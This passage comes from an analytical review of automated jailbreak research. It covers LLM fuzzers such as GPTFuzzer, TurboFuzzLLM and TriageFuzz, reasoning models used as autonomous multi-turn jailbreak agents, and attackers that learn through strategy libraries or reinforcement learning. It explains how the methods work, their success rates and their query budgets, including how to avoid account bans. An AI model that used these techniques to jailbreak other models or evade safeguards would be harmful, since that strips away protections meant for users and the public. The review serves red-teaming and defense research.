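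Search may matter more on a harder target. With Llama 2, only 34% of rounds succeeded, and nine questions remained unanswered after 1,000 rounds. Each question came up about ten times on average, so if all had been equally hard, about three should have remained. Some questions were therefore probably much harder than others. However, Gohil tested the selection rules only on GPT-3.5, an easy target on which the benefits of search are hard to detect.

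According to Gohil, the seeds worked so well because developers train new models to resist jailbreaks that are already public, so old templates lose their effect while new ones keep it for a time. The paper's evidence is one pair of examples, in which an old template that had worked on GPT-3.5 failed on GPT-4o and a new one succeeded. Yu and colleagues also show a template that stopped working after OpenAI updated GPT-3.5.

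If this is right, an attacker needs a steady supply of new seeds, and JBFuzz only partly automates producing them. ChatGPT wrote the templates at no charge, but Gohil chose their themes from earlier research on successful jailbreaks. If a developer trained a model to resist those themes, JBFuzz could not generate new ones.

### GPTFuzzer and the 59-fold gap

Most later fuzzers build on GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues released in 2023 and published the following year as LLM-Fuzzer. It starts with 77 human-written jailbreak templates. A language model mutates them in five ways, for example by shortening a template or blending it with another. A classifier classifies the replies, and successful templates join the pool of seeds, so the fuzzer can improve on its own results.

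The program keeps a family tree of templates to help it choose the next one. It favors branches that have done well but gives less credit to successes deep in the tree, which keeps it from choosing only from one family. On Llama 2, after 50,000 queries, the best five templates together succeeded on 85.0% of the questions, compared with 55.5% when the program chose templates at random. Switching off any one of the five kinds of mutation lowered the success rate by at most about six percentage points.

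Gohil compared the two fuzzers on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. On GPT-3.5, GPTFuzzer needed an average of 225 queries per question, 59 times as many as JBFuzz, which needed 3.8. On Llama 2, the averages were 345 for GPTFuzzer and 11 for JBFuzz. GPTFuzzer's success rates were 97% on GPT-3.5 and 90% on Llama 2, close to JBFuzz's 100% and 91%.

The GPTFuzzer figures come from a deliberately difficult test. Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether mutation could make failed templates work, so they kept only questions on which all 77 of GPTFuzzer's seed templates had failed with both models. Gohil took the questions for JBFuzz from GPTFuzzer's public code, but they had not been selected to defeat JBFuzz's new seeds. The difference in the number of queries therefore reflects the seeds at least as much as the search.

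The number of queries a fuzzer needs depends heavily on the test. In a later experiment, reported in *TurboFuzzLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran GPTFuzzer on GPT-3.5 with 200 HarmBench questions that they had not screened in this way. It needed 3.12 queries per jailbroken question, slightly fewer than JBFuzz. An attacker who switched from GPTFuzzer to JBFuzz should therefore not expect a 59-fold reduction in queries. The result doesn't show that GPTFuzzer is the better tool, though, because they had given it some improvements, including dropping each question after a success.

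Yu and colleagues' own test is better evidence that search can work, because the success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from zero to 97% within 500 queries per question. Some of that rise may come from repetition alone. A control that resent the original templates unchanged would have separated the effect of repetition from that of search.

### Starting with no seeds

*Papillon* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuzzer that writes its own seeds, so the attacker doesn't have to supply them. It starts with an empty pool, and a helper model reads each question and writes a template to fit it. Templates that succeed go into the pool, and the fuzzer adapts them to the remaining questions. It also keeps its prompts short, because providers charge by length.

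With up to 100 queries per question, PAPILLON succeeded on 90% of questions against GPT-3.5, 80% against GPT-4 and 82% against Gemini Pro. It succeeded on 58% against the small version of Llama 2 and 64% against the much newer Llama 3.3 70B. The helper model did not need to be powerful, since PAPILLON still succeeded on 80% of questions against GPT-4 when Gong and colleagues used small open models in that role instead of GPT-3.5. However, people had specified the kinds of scenario that the helper could write, so the design of the attacks was not entirely automated.

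The reported query counts need some care. Gong and colleagues averaged only over the questions on which PAPILLON succeeded, which gives 27.2 queries for GPT-4. If each failed question used up all 100 of its queries, the total for 100 questions would be

80 × 27.2 + 20 × 100 = 4,176 queries,

or about 52 for each success. The same calculation for Llama 2 raises the figure from 37 to about 110. Larger budgets helped only up to a point, as some questions still resisted after more than 150 queries.

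PAPILLON is also one of the few fuzzers that researchers have tested against a classifier safeguard. When Gong and colleagues added Llama Guard, a classifier built on Llama 2 7B, the fuzzer's success rate fell from 90% to 64% against GPT-3.5 and from 80% to 64% against GPT-4. It barely changed against the four small open models. Adding a second defense, which randomly alters copies of the prompt and compares the replies, lowered the rate against GPT-4 to 52%. Both defenses are much simpler than the safeguards around the leading models of 2026, so the drop is a poor guide to how well those safeguards would work.

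### Wasting fewer queries

Goel and colleagues at Amazon Web Services wanted to produce many jailbreaks for testing and training models. They found that GPTFuzzer's templates often succeeded on the same easy questions, and that it wasted queries by trying every new template on every question. Their program, TurboFuzzLLM, has twice as many kinds of mutation as GPTFuzzer and learns which ones suit which templates. It also stops testing a template early if the template fails on all of the first few questions.

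Each fuzzer had 4,000 queries for 200 questions. On GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of the questions, using about 20 queries per success, while GPTFuzzer succeeded on 28%, using about 73.

Goel and colleagues then removed the improvements one group at a time. The full version's 98% fell to:

- 76% without the new rules for choosing templates and mutations
- 54% without the new mutations
- 31% without the rule for abandoning bad templates early

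The biggest gain thus came from a simple way to save queries. Testing a bad template on all 200 questions uses a twentieth of the query budget, so GPTFuzzer could try only a few dozen templates. With five times the budget, GPTFuzzer reached 69%. Much of TurboFuzzLLM's advantage would therefore matter less to an attacker with free queries, such as one running an open-weight model at home, than to one who must pay for each query or avoid a ban.

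On 100 questions that the fuzzer had never seen, the full set of templates succeeded on at least 95% with each of six models, without further fuzzing. The best single template succeeded on 69% to 91%, depending on the model. If the threshold for a universal jailbreak is half the questions, that template would count as one, at least against models with no further safeguards. An attacker could do the search once and then reuse the result with a query or two per question until the developer patched it.

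Developers can also use a fuzzer's output for defense. Goel and colleagues took 1,171 prompts that had jailbroken Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, paired each with a safe reply and trained the model on them. The old templates' success rate on the 100 new questions fell from 100% to 35%. When they ran the fuzzer again on the retrained model, it succeeded on 26% of questions, down from 100%, and the number of queries per success rose from about 7 to 76.

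The retrained model had therefore learned to resist more than the exact prompts in its training data, though a new search still found successful attacks for a quarter of the questions. Goel and colleagues did not report whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests. They also tested models from other companies but left out the results because of "business constraints", and said the main conclusions were the same.

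### Fuzzers in 2026

More recently, researchers have tried to make fuzzers estimate how close a failed prompt came to succeeding. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes TriageFuzz, which runs a small open model alongside the target. TriageFuzz uses the open model's internal activity to estimate how strongly each prompt invites a refusal and which words are responsible. An attacker model rewrites mainly those words, and the program directs more of its queries to the failed prompts that seem closest to success. This is closer to coverage guidance than anything in JBFuzz, because the program can use a failed attempt to guide the next one.

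The approach assumes that different models refuse for similar reasons. Chen and colleagues estimated how likely several open models were to refuse a set of prompts, and found correlations of around 0.9 between most pairs of models. Some of that agreement is unsurprising because the set mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones, which any safety-trained model should tell apart. The attack results are stronger evidence. On all three models in that comparison, TriageFuzz did better than a version that chose which words to change at random, so the guidance improved the search at least in those tests.

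TriageFuzz succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 84% with GPT-4o, using no more than 25 queries per request. It reached 90% on Gemma 7B with a limit of 18 queries, while the best competing method needed 62.

The table gives each fuzzer's reported success rates, as shares of requests, on three frequent targets.

| Fuzzer | Starting seeds | Queries allowed per request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 2 7B |
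|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 77 human-written templates | up to 500 | 97% | – | 90% |
| PAPILLON | none | up to 100 | 90% | – | 58% |
| TurboFuzzLLM | existing templates | 20 on average | 100% | 98% | – |
| JBFuzz | new templates from ChatGPT | 10 on average | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| TriageFuzz | the request itself | up to 25 | 94% | 84% | – |

These results cannot be ranked against each other because the studies used different questions, judges and budgets. Such choices can change the results considerably. In tests of GPTFuzzer on Gemma 7B using HarmBench, Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 36.5% within 25 queries per request, while Goel and colleagues measured 100% with an average of 13 queries. But Goel and colleagues had improved the fuzzer's engineering, and they let it share its budget across all the questions and reuse good templates.

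Chen and colleagues chose small query budgets because providers limit queries and may suspend accounts. If each failure carries a 5% risk of a ban, as assumed earlier, an account has about a 29% chance of surviving 24 failures but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving 224. A fuzzer that needs 25 queries therefore remains a threat, while one that needs 225 is practically useless without a large supply of accounts.

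Other fuzzers now vary different parts of the input. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), for instance, mutates chat templates, the fixed formatting that separates a user's message from the model's reply. An attacker can usually change that formatting on an open-weight model but not on a hosted one.

The models in these experiments are much older than the ones now in wide use. TriageFuzz appeared in March 2026, but its named targets date from 2024 or earlier, and several generations of models have since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Attack success rates on these older models can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, whose developers have been able to learn from these papers and have added further safeguards. The methods may still work on such models, but an attacker would probably need new seeds and more queries.

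## Laboratory experiments with reasoning models as attackers

An attacker model can answer a refusal with a different argument, whereas a fuzzer only records each reply as a pass or a fail. If the model can also generate the ideas for those arguments, people no longer need to supply new seeds. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem well suited to this. In February 2026, researchers reported that four such models, working without supervision, had jailbroken other models on 97.14% of requests. That figure pools results from 36 pairings of attacker and target, and most individual conversations failed.

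### Earlier attacker models

Before this, attacker models relied heavily on scaffolding, the instructions, helper models and fixed procedures that researchers build around a model. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and verdict and tries again. The target sees each prompt without the earlier ones, so PAIR produces a series of rewrites rather than a conversation. The researchers wrote three detailed sets of instructions for the attacker, each with examples, and ran 30 searches in parallel with up to three tries in each.

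PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna, 48% against GPT-4 and 4% against Llama 2. Against two early Claude models, it succeeded on 3% and 0%. A successful attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents.

In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta (2024) had an attacker model converse with a target model for up to five turns. They gave the attacker descriptions of seven known jailbreak techniques and had it write an observation, a thought and a strategy before each message. The attacker was a general-purpose model trained to help regardless of safety, so its refusals were not a problem. GOAT succeeded on 97% of requests against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo, counting a request as a success if any of ten conversations produced an unsafe reply.

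Commercial models usually refuse to attack other models. For a method called J2, a human red-teamer at Scale AI wrote a conversation that got a Claude model to agree, and the same text worked on most of the other models the company tried. The model that agrees then repeatedly plans an attack, carries it out and reviews what went wrong. A separate judge scores each attack, because attackers that graded their own work counted too many failures as successes. Scale AI's *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, a summary of the first version, gives success rates against GPT-4o of 93% and 91% for two attacker models and 98% for human red-teamers.

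*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the most elaborate scaffolding. One model plans up to 50 approaches to a request, a second carries on the conversation, a third scores every reply, and a fourth step rewrites messages that lower the score. The attacker was Qwen2.5 32B, which is not a reasoning model. The system succeeded on 94.3% of requests against GPT-4o and, with a larger budget, on 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of its success came from the number of plans. In a test on a small Llama model with extra safety training, the success rate rose from 70.7% with ten plans per request to 97.6% with 40.

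### The 2026 experiment

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) argue in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* that reasoning models make this scaffolding unnecessary. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The nine targets included both reasoning and non-reasoning models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also an attacker. The researchers used Grok 3 to generate 70 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime and weapons, and checked them by hand.

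Each attacker received one set of instructions, which named the request and explained the task. The target received only a one-line instruction to be helpful, followed by a greeting. The two models then exchanged messages for ten turns with no human involvement. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with something harmless and work gradually toward the request. With the cooking assistant as the target, for example, the attacker might discuss kitchens and baking for several turns before mentioning brownies.

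Each of the 4 attackers tried all 70 requests on each of the 9 targets, producing 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The study averaged the three scores, so a reply reached 5 only if all three judges gave it a 5. That is a much stricter standard than counting every non-refusal as a success. Two of the judges were also targets, however, so they graded some of their own replies.

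### What the 97.14% counts

The researchers counted a request as jailbroken if any reply to it, from any target in conversation with any attacker, got the top score of 5. Each request drew 360 replies, ten from each of the 36 pairings. At least one reply scored 5 for 68 of the 70 requests, or 97.14%. This is the "any attacker succeeded" rate from the dessert table, extended to include any target. A later update of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the number as an "overall success rate" without this explanation, and a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that one attack succeeds.

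The rates for single models are more informative, although each attacker's row below still pools results against nine targets, and each target's row pools results from four attackers.

| Role | Model | Requests with a top score (of 70) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 90% |
| Attacker | Grok 3 Mini | 61 | 87.14% |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% |
| Attacker | Qwen3 235B | 9 | 12.86% |
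| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90% |
| Target | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% |
| Target | Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.43% |
| Target | GPT-4o | 43 | 61.43% |
| Target | o4-mini | 24 | 34.29% |
| Target | Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.86% |
| Target | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.86% |

In 280 conversations each, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to two requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 63, so the choice of target mattered at least as much as the choice of attacker.

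These counts set lower and upper limits on how often a single conversation succeeded. The seven targets in the table had 1,960 conversations in all. Their counts add up to 255, and each counted request needs at least one successful conversation, so at least 13% succeeded. For each pairing, the number of successes can't exceed the number of requests on which that attacker succeeded against any target, or the number on which any attacker succeeded against that target. Qwen3, for example, can't have succeeded on more than nine requests with any one target. Adding up these limits for all 28 pairings gives at most 806 successful conversations, or 41%. Whatever happened with the other two targets, fewer than half of the 2,520 conversations can have reached the top score.

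The share of individual replies with a top score was lower still, ranging from 2.31% for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. These figures understate the danger because the early turns of a conversation are often harmless by design, and an attacker may need only one good answer.

The pooled figure of 97.14% is useful for someone who doesn't care which model answers, because they can simply target the weakest one. DeepSeek-V3 alone accounts for nearly all of that figure. For a developer who wants to know how well a particular model resists attack, the relevant figure is in that model's row.

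Some uncertainty remains about the top scores. The judges agreed well on the scale as a whole but only moderately on exact scores (0.516 after allowing for chance). The three researchers scored 100 randomly chosen replies, and their averages closely matched the judges'. But a random sample of that size would include only about two to eight replies with a top score, so this check provides little evidence about those scores. The researchers verified some of the content but could not confirm that all of it was accurate, or that instructions rated as usable would work.

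### When the attackers stopped

The attackers differed in what they did once a target began to help. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped asking. Sometimes it identified the jailbreak and refused to continue, citing ethical or safety concerns, and sometimes it just summarized what the target had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail and practical examples. It therefore had the highest average score over all turns (2.19, compared with 1.85 for DeepSeek-R1), although it succeeded on slightly fewer requests.

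Qwen3 235B mostly failed. It often told the target its planned tactics, although it had been instructed not to. At other times it confused the two roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak instead of carrying it out.

An attacking model that stops after one answer would be of limited use for the extended misuse that concerns OpenAI most. But these refusals are weak protection, because the person running the attack can choose a more persistent model, such as Grok 3 Mini, or remove the refusals from an open-weight one.

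### Whether reasoning was the cause

In the first of two control experiments, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the 70 requests directly to each target, with no attacker. Average scores were below 0.6 for every target. DeepSeek-V3 had the most top scores, on three of the 70 requests, compared with 63 in the main experiment, where attackers held conversations with the targets.

The comparison is uneven, though, because DeepSeek-V3 had one chance per request in the control and 40 in the main experiment. Some of the gain may come from repetition alone, as in Best-of-N jailbreaking. A control that sent each target 40 rewordings of the request would have shown how much the conversation added.

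The second control used the same instructions but replaced the attacker with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. The researchers ran it on a random subset of requests and got 900 replies, corresponding to ten requests with all nine targets. Only four replies got the top score. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates.

The four top scores in 900 replies can't be compared directly with the 97.14%, because the first figure is a share of replies and the second a share of requests. If DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning attacker, had done as well as the reasoning models did on average, we would expect between about 21 and 71 top scores in 900 replies, depending on the category. It therefore did worse by a factor of at least five, which is a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 is a sensible choice for the comparison because DeepSeek built R1 on the same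 base model.

Still, a test of one model on about ten requests can't settle the matter. The researchers had refined their instructions in extensive tests with reasoning models in mind, and DeepSeek-V3 might have needed different ones. Reasoning was also evidently not enough on its own. Qwen3, a reasoning model, had an average score of 0.55, lower than DeepSeek-V3's 0.885, though the two averages cover different sets of requests. A cleaner test would have been to have the same model attack the same targets with and without reasoning, which was possible because users can switch reasoning off in both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.

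*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the J2 work, made a broader comparison, testing three reasoning and three non-reasoning attackers on 200 requests. The reasoning models found successful attacks in fewer cycles, which suggests that they learned more from their failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning on, reached a 97.5% success rate against GPT-4o. But when the researchers supplied eight strategies from experienced human red-teamers, the non-reasoning models also became strong attackers, able to carry out a good plan even if they were slower to think of one.

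Reasoning probably helps a model to attack, but mainly by doing work that people would otherwise build into the scaffolding. X-Teaming achieved a 94.3% success rate against GPT-4o with a non-reasoning attacker by giving the planning to another model. GOAT gave its attacker written instructions to think before each message.

The instructions given to an attacking model can matter as much as the choice of model. DeepSeek-R1 was the most successful attacker in the 2026 experiment, but Kritz and colleagues could not use it because, with their instructions, it treated the harmful request as one it should answer itself and refused.

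### How autonomous the attackers were

The attackers were autonomous in the sense that no person intervened in the 2,520 conversations. But Hagendorff and colleagues had told them in their instructions that the attack would take several turns, how to handle refusals and which kinds of persuasion to try. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. The attackers mostly used the kinds of persuasion suggested in the full instructions, and the researchers saw little additional creativity.

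Human expertise thus went into writing the instructions instead of into each attack. This saves effort, because one set of instructions served for all 70 requests and nine targets, and anyone who obtained it could use it without understanding it. (The researchers have not published theirs.) The arrangement is also much simpler than X-Teaming's. But a person still has to provide a good starting point, as with the seeds for a fuzzer.

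Autonomy was also limited because every conversation ran for ten turns, even if the attack had already succeeded. According to *SEMA-Auto* (2026), earlier multi-turn attacks either fixed the stopping point in advance or left it to a judge, while its own attacker is trained to decide when to stop.

The abstract calls jailbreaking by this method inexpensive, but the main text gives no dollar figure. The number of messages gives a rough idea of the cost. DeepSeek-R1 sent 6,300 messages (70 × 9 × 10) and got top-scoring replies to 63 requests, an average of 100 messages per successful request. An attacker who stopped after the first success and avoided the most resistant targets would need far fewer.

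### A reminder that blocked most attacks

The researchers also tried a simple defense. They ended every message to the target with a fixed reminder to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for harmful help or led toward it. DeepSeek-R1 then attacked all nine targets with ten of the requests. Five of the 900 replies got the top score.

The result is again best compared with a few dozen top scores, not with 97.14%. The reduction was still substantial, with the average score falling from 1.84 to 0.86. The reminder addresses the main advantage of a long conversation, that each message may look innocent alone. Hagendorff and colleagues did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse harmless requests, such as those from a novelist or a nurse whose conversation might drift toward a sensitive subject for good reasons.

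This test is also the study's closest evidence on whether attacks could be continuous. DeepSeek-R1 had ten turns to find a way around the reminder and rarely did. But its instructions were unchanged, and nobody gave it the results of the failed conversations to learn from. A person or a better program might have adapted the instructions within a day.

### Alignment regression

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that their results document an "alignment regression", in which stronger reasoning makes models better at undermining the safety training of other models. Each new generation could weaken the protection of earlier, less capable ones. This runs against developers' common expectation that more capable models will be easier to align.

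The four attackers date from about the same period, so they can't show a trend over generations. Larger models in this small group weren't always more successful, as Qwen3 235B did far worse than Grok 3 Mini, which xAI sells as its smaller model. Testing the claim requires many attackers and targets of different abilities.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. They took 22 open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families and trained them further to remove their refusals, so that unwillingness to attack would not distort the results. These attackers used four existing methods, including PAIR, on 29 targets with 50 requests each. The researchers counted a request as jailbroken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded, and kept the result of the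 best method for each pairing. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

The attackers' average success rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores. More capable targets were also harder to jailbreak, and success dropped sharply once the target outscored the attacker. What mattered for a given pairing was the gap between the two models. To describe it, the researchers convert each percentage *p* with the function

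logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which is zero at 50% and stretches out the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. If *a* is the attacker's exam score, *t* the target's and ASR the share of requests jailbroken, their typical curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)) − 0.79.

The table applies this curve to two made-up generations of models, an older one that scores 60% on the exam and a newer one that scores 80%.

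| | Older target (60%) | Newer target (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older attacker (60%) | 31% | 8% |
| Newer attacker (80%) | 71% | 31% |

When a new generation arrives, the success rate of attacks on the older target rises from 31% to 71%. This is the part of alignment regression that the evidence supports, and it matters for any model that stays in use after better attackers become available. But the newer target is as safe from newer attackers as the older one was from attackers of its own time. If both sides improve together, the curve predicts no overall decline in safety. It also predicts that an attacker who doesn't improve will gradually become ineffective, and Panfilov and colleagues expect this to happen to human red-teamers.

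The curve should be treated with caution. The best attacker in the study scored only about 62%, so the bottom row of the table is an extrapolation. None of the attackers were reasoning models. The most capable closed models, including OpenAI's o3, served only as targets, and all outscored every attacker. However, the curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family predicted attack success rates against those closed models well. An attacker trained specially for jailbreaking could be much more dangerous than its exam score implies.

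Safety training can also affect a model's resistance more than capability does. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict, possibly because Meta had trained them to refuse so readily that they sometimes turned down harmless requests. In the 2026 experiment, Llama 3.1 70B gave top-scoring answers to 23 requests, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to 50, and Claude 4 Sonnet to two. Claude 4 Sonnet's result is also hard to explain by a gap in capability alone.

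One finding from Kritz and colleagues favors the stronger version of the claim. They had models attack copies of themselves, so the gap between attacker and target was always zero. According to the curve, the success rate should stay about the same from one generation to the next. Instead, it rose over a year for Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models. Attack skill may have improved faster than resistance in that period, or the older models may have been poor or reluctant attackers, which would have kept their success rates low however weak their defenses were.

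Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with its scores in science and mathematics. This doesn't prove that knowledge of people is the cause, because all the scores tend to rise together. But the finding fits the 2026 experiment, in which the attackers used flattery and rapport in about 85% of cases. It suggests that a model's skill at persuasion may predict its success as an attacker better than its skill at solving problems does.

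### Newer targets

No direct replication of the 2026 experiment on newer models seems to have appeared. The closest large study is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were open-weight Qwen models with their refusals removed, used in two fixed procedures. One was a tree search, which tries several versions of a prompt, develops the promising ones and drops the rest. The other rewrote the request once to make it more persuasive. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judges voted that it was.

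| Target | Tree search | Single rewrite | Both combined | Tree search, answered attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 12.1% |

The first three columns show shares of attempts, where an attempt is one run of a procedure on one request. These rates are much lower than 97%, but they are for a single attacker against a single target, and they would rise if the study pooled several attackers. They still amount to more than 400 harmful answers from the most resistant model. Over half of the successful tree searches on the two Fable models succeeded at the first of three steps, so longer refinement added relatively little.

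A single persuasive rewrite succeeded against Fable 5.1, the newest model, 18 times as often as against Fable 5. Part of the difference may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer Qwen model against Fable 5.1 and did not rerun the Fable 5 tests with it. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of attempts, and when it did answer, tree search worked almost as often as on Opus 4.8, so much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from answering less often.

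Attacks that respond to the target did far better than fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it into pieces. Franco made nearly 47,000 attempts with fixed disguises on each of the two earlier models, and no more than 0.17% succeeded on either model. The study did not reproduce the full safeguards of a commercial product, which would probably lower all of these rates.

Results from smaller studies are mixed. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and in one of five with each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three of the four successes came on the first message, and only the one with GPT-5.2 clearly depended on adapting to a refusal. The attacker refused to write three of its messages to Gemini, which made Gemini look more resistant than it was. Five conversations per model are too few to rank the three models.

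*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) casts doubt on the value of adapting to the target's responses. With the same amount of computing, writing many independent prompts succeeded more often than refining one, provided that the attacker was good at following instructions. In Kritz and colleagues' earlier study, by contrast, no attacker produced a useful attack before seeing how the target responded. The two studies used different attackers and instructions, and a good initial prompt may reduce the need to learn from failures.

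*Jailbreak-Zero* also reports that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded for 14% of requests at the minimal reasoning setting, 23% at low and none at medium. At medium, the service rejected most prompts with an error message before the model replied. The researchers suspect a separate safeguard caused this, so the zero is probably not evidence that more reasoning made the model itself safe.

In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI compared the two approaches on a more recent target, a model from the GPT-5 series. An attacker model with no special training tried to make the target disobey its developer's instructions, either by writing independent attempts or by testing and revising its attacks. Under both approaches, the attacker succeeded more often when it could make more queries.

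## Laboratory experiments with attackers that learn

An attacker such as PAIR starts from scratch with each new request, so if it needs 50 queries today, it will need about 50 tomorrow. If the developer blocks its method, someone has to give it another. Continuous attacks would require software that improves from one request to the next and finds its own replacement methods. Researchers have built systems that improve without human help, at least for a while, but people supplied the starting material, and in most of the experiments the target never changed.

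*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts automated attackers by what they keep for later use. Some keep a library of written strategies that an otherwise unchanged attacker model can look up. Others keep changes to the attacker model itself, made through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks and makes similar ones more likely. Some of the newest systems keep a better attack program, which a coding agent produces by rewriting the algorithm, testing each new version and building on whatever works best.

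### Libraries of past strategies

In *AutoDAN-Turbo*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a system that starts with an empty library of strategies. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a scoring model rates the reply. When one prompt's reply scores higher than another's, a further model describes the difference between the prompts and stores it as a strategy. Suppose the cooking assistant refuses to give a brownie recipe, but a reworded request gets a list of ingredients. The system files what changed under the assistant's refusal. When the assistant later uses similar words to refuse a tiramisu recipe, the attacker looks up that strategy.

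The system practiced on the 400 requests in HarmBench. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and tested the system on the same requests. Averaged over eight models, it succeeded on 57.7% of requests, compared with 33.1% for the best competing method and 22.8% for PAIR. Success fell by less than 4% on requests from other collections, which suggests that testing on the practice requests did not greatly inflate the results. Success varied widely by target. It was 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo, but only 1.6% on Claude 2.1 for a version with a smaller attacker model.

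Strategies learned on one model also worked against another. With a library of 21 strategies learned on Llama 2 7B, the system succeeded on 27.5% of requests against that model and 48.0% against Gemini Pro. The Gemini Pro result is partly due to that model being an easy target, since PAIR reached 43.0% against it without a library.

After the system had gone 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy, Liu and colleagues added seven from other researchers' papers. Its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo then rose from 88.5% to 93.4%, and its library grew by 14 strategies, so the system found at least seven itself. This suggests that it could not have kept learning indefinitely without human ideas.

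*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks for recent papers on jailbreaking, picks promising methods and writes code for them. The agent adds a new attack to its library once the attack succeeds on at least 30% of a small test set, and a memory records which combinations of attacks work. The library began with four human-made attacks, and the agent added eight. The table shows the share of 240 HarmBench requests on which attacks succeeded.

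| Target | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 76% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 2% | 28% |

The result on Claude stands out, but a single expert-written prompt from the starting library had a 14% success rate there by itself. On Llama 3.1 70B, the agent's additions alone succeeded on 78% of requests, about the same as the four human-made attacks alone (75%). However, several of those additions were published techniques that the agent had only turned into code. A system like this can keep up with new research without supervision, but only if people continue to publish it.

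### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The training procedure in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) is typical. The attacker model writes 16 attacks for each of 96 requests, and a classifier judges the target's replies. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write attacks like those that did better than the others for the same request.

A well-defended target slows the attacker's learning as well as its attacks, because this training only works if some attacks succeed. If only success is rewarded and all 16 attacks on a request fail, they all get the same reward and the attacker learns nothing from them. When each attack has a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 16 succeeds only about 15% of the time, so the attacker learns from only about 14 of the 96 requests. At a 0.1% chance, it learns from one or two.

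*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested a simple reward-guided search for prompt injections against leading AI agents. With a budget of about $10 and five queries per case, the search's success rate stayed at 0%. The researchers caution that this result sets no upper limit on what a fully trained attacker could do.

One remedy is to reward partial progress. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared 42 successful jailbreaks of a small reasoning model with 58 failures and found that the model's internal attention differed between the two groups. They used that difference as the reward, so one failed prompt could score higher than another, similar to the feedback a software fuzzer gets from code coverage.

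Lin and colleagues trained their attacker against three open models, because computing the reward requires access to the target's internals, and then used it on two closed ones. They report higher success rates than existing methods. But only a very small network in the attacker learned. It chose among 17 prompt-rewriting techniques designed by people, and GPT-4 did the rewriting, so the attacker could learn when to use each technique but couldn't invent new ones.

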